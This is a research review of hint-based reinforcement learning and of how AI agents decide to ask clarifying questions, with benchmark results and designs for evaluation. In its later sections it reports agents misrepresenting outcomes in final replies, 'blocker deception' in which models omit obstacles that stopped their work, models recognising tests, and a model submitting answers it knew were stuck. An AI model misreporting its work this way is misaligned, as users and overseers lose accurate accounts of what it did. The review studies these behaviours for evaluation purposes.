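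*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested when to give hints. The model gets none for the first 15% of training. After that, if it fails every attempt at a problem, it receives a relevant concept, then a plan, then a concrete calculation step, and the hints stop as soon as it succeeds. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method averaged 50.9% on seven math tests, compared with 45.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When hints were available from the start of training, the average was 9.2% lower in relative terms, or about 46%, which removed most of the gain. Giving only the most concrete hints produced 48.4%.

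This resembles the classroom result that an early attempt makes later help more useful. But here the unaided period is the start of the whole training run, whereas students in Kapur's experiments attempted the same problem that the teacher then explained. Some of the seven tests are also very small. The gain from 30.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 is four problems out of 30.

*MENTOR* (Yue, Yu et al., 2026) imitates a teacher more closely. When the model in training fails all four attempts at a problem, a larger model reads them, identifies the misunderstanding they share, and writes a hint that addresses it without giving the answer. Another step checks the hint and sends it back if it is too vague. Qwen3-4B averaged 87.7% on math tests with this method, 83.8% with hints prepared in advance, and 82.8% with no hints. Without the diagnosis of the failed attempts, the score dropped to 83.2%. Classroom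 studies likewise found that a teacher's explanation works best when it builds on what students tried.

#### Do the gains reach new kinds of task?

Both teams trained models on mathematics and then tested them on other subjects. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, and Yue and colleagues used MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects.

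| Method and test | Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Hints after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaf-GRPO, science questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.3 | 37.3 |
| Scaf-GRPO, science questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3 | 35.8 |
| MENTOR, general knowledge | Qwen3-4B | 71.4 | 78.6 |
| MENTOR, general knowledge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| MENTOR, general knowledge | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 20.0 |

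All five comparisons favor hints, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the largest gain on it is about ten questions. A rival method that supplies worked solutions without waiting for the model to fail also scored 37.3% with the same model, so the timing of the help may not explain the gain. MENTOR's general-knowledge scores are all multiples of one-seventieth, which suggests a sample of only 70 questions. Random guessing on these four-option questions would score 25%, and two of the three models scored below that after ordinary reinforcement learning, so some of their improvement may come from giving answers in a format the test can read.

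*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) also reports that training with abstract hints gives better results on unfamiliar tasks than training with partial answers. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared models trained on programming problems with and without hints, once both had learned the training problems equally well. The models given hints learned faster, however, they transferred less well to distant problems. The paper suggests that their solutions stayed specific to the problems that came with hints. It did not test whether delaying the hints would help.

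*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found much the same in physics. During training, the model received hints that set up the problem, less and less often until it got none. Attempts with hints did better early in training, but the advantage disappeared once the hints were gone. The final model scored 0.009 higher than one trained without hints, a difference well within chance, while the training itself had added 0.098. In another experiment, the researchers inserted correct solutions produced with hints wherever all of the model's own attempts had failed. The share of those problems that the model could solve rose from 12% to 59%, but it did no better on similar problems.

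When Scaf-GRPO trains the model on a successful attempt made with a hint, it keeps the hint in the prompt, so strictly speaking the model learns what to do when it has a hint. Removing the hint would train the behavior the designer wants, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that this made training unstable. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a compromise. It trains a second model to write hints and favors hints that lead to solutions the first model would have been fairly likely to produce without them. A hint that gives away too much may lead to a correct answer that the model could never have reached alone, and the model then learns little that it can use without the hint.

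All of these methods give the model the complete problem and withhold how to solve it. The hint also arrives automatically, so the model never has to recognize that it needs one or ask for it. *What Outcome RL Buys* tried to teach something closer to that skill by fine-tuning a model on 210 physics solutions that each opened with questions written by a stronger model. The model learned to open 99% of its own solutions with questions, but it did no better than a model trained on the same solutions without the questions.

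## Testing whether the behavior carries over to new tasks

Counting questions is a poor test, because the physics model opened nearly all its solutions with questions and gained nothing from them. A designer who claims that withholding information improved generalization needs evidence that the model does better on unfamiliar tasks and that the missing information is the reason.

### Four copies of one model

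To isolate the effect of withholding, a designer can train four copies of one base model on the same varied tasks, such as flight bookings.

| Copy | What it gets in training | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every request in full | The right booking |
| Correct-only | The same requests, half of them missing a detail | The right booking |
| Abstain | The same as correct-only | The right booking, or declining when a detail is missing |
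| Ask | The same as correct-only, plus a simulated user who answers questions | The right booking, minus a small price per question |

Comparing the correct-only copy with the complete copy shows the effect of withholding alone. Comparing the abstain copy with the correct-only copy shows what the reward for declining adds, and comparing the ask copy with the same baseline shows what permission to ask adds. Half of the requests stay complete because otherwise a model could do well by declining or asking every time.

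The four copies also need equal amounts of computing. Training them on the same number of requests wouldn't ensure this, because a conversation with questions is longer than a single reply. It seems fairest to match the amount of text the copies generate and to report the number of requests as well. Each copy also needs to be trained with several random seeds, given how much D'Amour and colleagues' models varied between seeds.

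### Five kinds of test

| Test | What the flight assistant might get | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks | A request that names Portland, Maine | It asks or declines anyway |
| New kinds of gap | A trip covered by a fare rule nobody mentioned | It learned to check only cities |
| New domains | "Send the report to the team" | It learned only about travel |
| Strict output formats | An instruction to reply with an airport code and nothing else | It guesses when the format leaves no room for a question |
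| Real users | People planning their own trips | It relies on habits of the simulated user |

Gaps that become apparent only during the work are a good example of a new kind of gap. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps in each. One task is to count "quick pit stops", but "quick" isn't defined, and an agent may not realize this until it looks at the data. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the request. Training on "Portland", where the gap is visible in the wording, gives no practice at finding gaps during the work.

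The test with strict formats is included because GPT-5.2 failed to report missing images far more often when it was told to give only the answer.

Testing with real users is the most expensive option and hard to replace. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, had a model play the user in web tasks and checked its answers to agents' questions. Of the answers, 78% added details not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. The paper also cites an experiment in which 451 people took the place of simulated users in another benchmark. The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. A model trained with simulated users may therefore get vaguer requests in real use than in training.

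Whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on the training data, so the developer has to disclose how the two are related. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The test cases came from the same data as the training cases, so the card warns that they can't measure generalization to new attacks. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note identifying which alignment tests it had built after training. The note also cautions that a test with no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

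### What to count

Four measures cover most of what a designer needs. The confident-error rate is the share of tasks in which the model gives a wrong answer without mentioning a gap or an assumption. Final success is the share of tasks that turn out as the user intended. The other two concern questions:

$$\text{needed questions asked} = \frac{\text{gaps the model asked about}}{\text{gaps only the user could fill}}$$

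$$\text{needless questions} = \frac{\text{questions that match no such gap}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The phrase "only the user could fill" matters because an agent doesn't need to ask about something it can find in the user's calendar, even if the request left it out. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, separates details that an agent could find in the user's history from those that only the user knows. The best agent asked about 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. Depending on the agent, 60% to 77% of questions were necessary. Agents given a separate clarification phase asked more questions and succeeded more often, but a smaller share of their questions was necessary.

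Trinh and colleagues combine the two question measures into one score. With $R$ as the share of needed questions asked and $P$ as the share of questions that were *not* needless, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five gaps has $R = 80\%$ and $P = 8\%$. The plain average of the two is 44%, but $F_1$ is only 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. $F_1$ still gives a missed question and a needless one equal weight, though missing a question is worse when the agent is buying a non-refundable ticket. A designer should report both $R$ and $P$, even when a single score is convenient for training.

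What a test counts can also change its result. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) counts an incomplete task as correctly recognized if the agent asks for clarification at any point. An assistant would get credit for asking about seats even if it then booked travel to the wrong Portland. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) is stricter. It measures how often agents that ask a question ask the right one, and how often the right question also moves the search forward.

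Testing whether a model knows when to ask for clarification requires both vague and complete instructions. Suppose two models each ask for clarification on 80% of vague instructions, but one asks on 10% of complete instructions and the other on 70%. If half of the instructions are vague, the first model decides correctly whether to ask 85% of the time, and the second 55%. *CLEAT* (2026) found differences of this kind among real training methods with similar rates of asking. Its own method asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete.

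### Better questions or better guesses

A success score can hide guessing. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents had to pick an item on a website when the request and a first-person view of the user's surroundings didn't settle which item the user meant. Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs. The paper's review of these successes found that in 69 of them, at least two items were still plausible when the agent chose. The agent got the answer by asking in only three of the 78. The agents may have been good at picking the likelier item, but a success score doesn't distinguish this from luck.

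A designer can separate the two abilities with a no-questions control, which means running the model on the same incomplete tasks with and without the ability to ask. Let $S_q$ be its success with questions and $S_0$ its success without them. Then

$$\text{change in guessing} = S_0^{\text{after}} - S_0^{\text{before}}$$

$$\text{change in asking} = (S_q - S_0)^{\text{after}} - (S_q - S_0)^{\text{before}}.$$

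In Pranav M R and colleagues' image study, for example, these come to −1.2 and +51.7 percentage points.

The control is informative only if asking questions can improve results on the tasks. Pu and colleagues gave several models programming tasks with missing details and counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79.0% without asking and did no better when it could ask, while GPT-5.2 improved by 22 points to 91%. Sonnet's result could mean that it asked badly or that it had already filled most gaps correctly.

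Trinh and colleagues went to the other extreme and kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking. Models therefore had to ask questions to do well, but this filter also excluded every case in which a sensible default would have been fine. They also ran each model with full information to show how well it could do if it asked all the right questions.

| Model and tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Needed questions asked | Questions that matched a gap |
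|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop in success is large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that independently finds each of four gaps 61% of the time would find all four in only 14% of attempts. The share of needed questions that the models asked is a fairer measure of how they handled missing information, though all of these models have since been replaced.

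The measured benefit of asking also depends on how often each meaning appears in the test. When Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3 the answers to clarifying questions about ambiguous factual questions, its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8% with meanings appearing about as often as users intend them, and from 22.7% to 40.8% with every meaning counted equally. A test in which nearly everyone means Oregon will make asking look less valuable than it is to travelers who mean Maine. Zhang and Choi also propose letting each system ask about the same fixed share of requests, which would compare the four copies at an equal burden on users.

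### How many tasks the comparison needs

Suppose the complete copy makes confident errors on 30% of incomplete tasks and the designer wants to detect a fall to 20% in another copy. The usual standards are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. If each copy gets its own sample of tasks, the number needed per copy is about

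$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates, and the two $z$ values, 1.96 and 0.84, come from the bell curve for the chosen standards. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.21 + 0.16)}{0.10^2} \approx 290.$$

Detecting a smaller difference, such as a fall from 30% to 25%, takes many more tasks, about 1,250 per copy. Four copies also allow six pairwise comparisons, and dividing the 5% false-positive rate among all six raises the original requirement from 290 tasks per copy to about 450.

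Giving every copy the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are easy or hard for all copies. If 15% of all tasks produce errors only in the first copy and 5% only in the second, the difference is still 10 points, but about 155 shared tasks are enough to detect it.

These figures apply to each kind of test separately. A conclusion about strict formats requires that many tasks with strict formats, and 290 variations on one booking template would count for far fewer than 290 tasks. The figures also apply only to comparisons between particular trained models. With only one training run per method, even thousands of test tasks would show that the two models differ but not that the training method caused the difference.

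### Recognizing a gap and acting on it

A model that books a trip to the wrong Portland may not have detected that there are two, or it may have detected the ambiguity and booked anyway. It needs practice at finding missing information in the first case, and mainly a reward for pointing it out in the second.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested the two abilities separately. They gave ten models 1,000 real search questions, of which human annotators had labeled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. In one setting, the model had to say whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, it was given only the question, and another model checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question.

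| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

GPT-4.1 recognized three-quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only roughly one in 300. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate, for example, fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Yet a passage about one meaning of a question is not evidence that the user had that meaning in mind.

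But the word "knowing" in the title overstates how well these models recognize ambiguity. The middle column, calculated from Su and Cardie's accuracy figures, shows that most of them also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Even the best models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flagged ambiguous questions only about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. Training a model to ask whenever it thinks a question is ambiguous, without improving its judgment, would therefore make it annoy users with many unnecessary questions.

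The classification also has no category for replies that state an assumption. If a model says it assumes the question is about the 1982 film of *Annie* and then answers, its reply counts as an ordinary answer, although replying this way is often best.

These are old models, but Trinh and colleagues saw something similar in Claude Opus 4.6. In 45% of the failures they attributed to alignment, rather than to logic or tool use, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

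Instructions can blur this distinction. In the human experiment in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), participants were told beforehand that some tasks might have no definite answer. That warning is reasonable for testing whether people can notice missing information. Users don't give assistants such a warning, so a test of everyday behavior has to leave it out.

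### Where current models stand

In OpenAI's published results, GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, asks for much less context in health conversations than GPT-5.2 did. OpenAI reports that the newer model is more precise when the user has already given enough information, but worse at seeking context when something may be missing. The overall score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, doesn't show this shift because it barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.6%.

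OpenAI also tracks over-asking, which it calls "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" and lists among deceptive behaviors. To estimate how common these behaviors would be in GPT-5.4, it took recent conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 regenerate the last reply, and labeled the new replies automatically. It saw no sign of a very large increase in misaligned behavior overall. For agents that operate a computer, OpenAI had previously trained in one fixed policy on when to ask for confirmation, but it trained GPT-5.4 to follow a policy that developers can adjust in the prompt. This resembles Berant and colleagues' method of stating the penalty for asking a question.

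The behavior OpenAI described for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is close to deciding whether to ask a question based on the value of information. According to OpenAI, Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In the programming tool Codex, it can keep working on other parts of a task while it waits for a reply. If the user doesn't reply, it goes ahead with sensible assumptions where appropriate, but it waits before consequential decisions. OpenAI gives examples of this behavior but doesn't report how often Astra asks needed or needless questions.

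Li, Cao and colleagues measured such rates for nine models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They started with 74 web tasks that had complete instructions. A model playing one of four kinds of user, such as a retired person or a busy manager, then rewrote each instruction in that user's words, often leaving out details.

| Model | Asked in information tasks (rewritten vs. complete) | Asked in action tasks (rewritten vs. complete) | Questions about something the user had left out |
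|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% vs. 21.1% | 53.5% vs. 25.0% | 15% of 158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% vs. 7.9% | 49.3% vs. 27.8% | 27% of 122 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% vs. 0.0% | 6.4% vs. 0.0% | 33% of 9 |

Astra and Opus asked far more questions than the other models, but in information tasks Astra asked almost as often when the instruction was complete as when it was missing a requirement. Across all nine models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted, and 53% were about one the user had already stated. Some of the questions that weren't about omissions were still needed, because in action tasks, such as sending an offer, many were requests for confirmation from users who had said they wanted to review the work first.

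The researchers also forced Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten requests, the average share of requirements it met went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference well within chance variation. On complete action tasks, its success rate fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks went from success to failure, and one from failure to success. In the five failures, the simulated user had replied with a new constraint, such as the wrong year, and Astra obeyed it. This is partly a flaw in the simulation, but real people also give careless answers to unnecessary questions.

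When a rewritten request led to a lower score, the agent had tried to do something the user asked for and got it wrong in 59.9% of cases. The user's omissions were the sole cause in 17.1%. Better questions can't fix the agent's errors in carrying out a request, so the four copies might differ little in final success on long tasks like these, even if their questions differed a lot.

The agents' final replies differed more. When a rewritten request lowered the score on an information task, Astra's final reply misrepresented the outcome 12% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus 5.5 and 60% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On action tasks, the rates were 14%, 6% and 28%, respectively.

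OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these next two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions for Codex users, but they don't remove the model's underlying tendency. A designer should therefore test with and without such instructions.

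GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that recognizes a test may report missing files more carefully than it would in ordinary work, which is another reason to include real users.

### What published studies compare

No published study appears to have trained all four copies. Shi and colleagues, who added unanswerable problems to math training, had the equivalent of the complete and abstain copies. Their altered problems had no right answer, so a correct-only copy could never have earned a reward on them. Training a correct-only copy requires tasks like the Portland booking, where the designer knows the missing fact and a guess can be right.

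Li, Wu and Meng came close to training the ask copy when they rewarded only accuracy on financial tables, but they had no copy trained on complete requests. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a more structured method, but both reward the model for abstaining. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* uses a single reward that ranks a question above a conditional answer and a conditional answer above abstention, and penalizes unsupported assumptions. This may well be the better way to train a model, but it can't show which part of the reward caused the model's behavior.

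The best evidence on new domains comes from Trinh and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 120 tasks from one of two domains, databases or programming. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that matched a gap and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also earned points equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training only on database tasks, the model asked better questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than in the domain it had trained on. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, not just rules of thumb about databases.

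That is encouraging, but the test used only 30 tasks per domain. By the formula above, separate samples of that size could reliably detect a fall in errors from 30% only if the rate dropped to roughly 4% or lower. Both domains also used the same tool for asking, with the same fixed reply to irrelevant questions, and every task had at least three gaps. The model could therefore have improved in the new domain by learning that using this tool usually helps. Adding tasks with no gaps would show whether it also avoids asking when it has all the information it needs. Training a second copy on the same 120 tasks with nothing missing would show how much of the gain came from the gaps.
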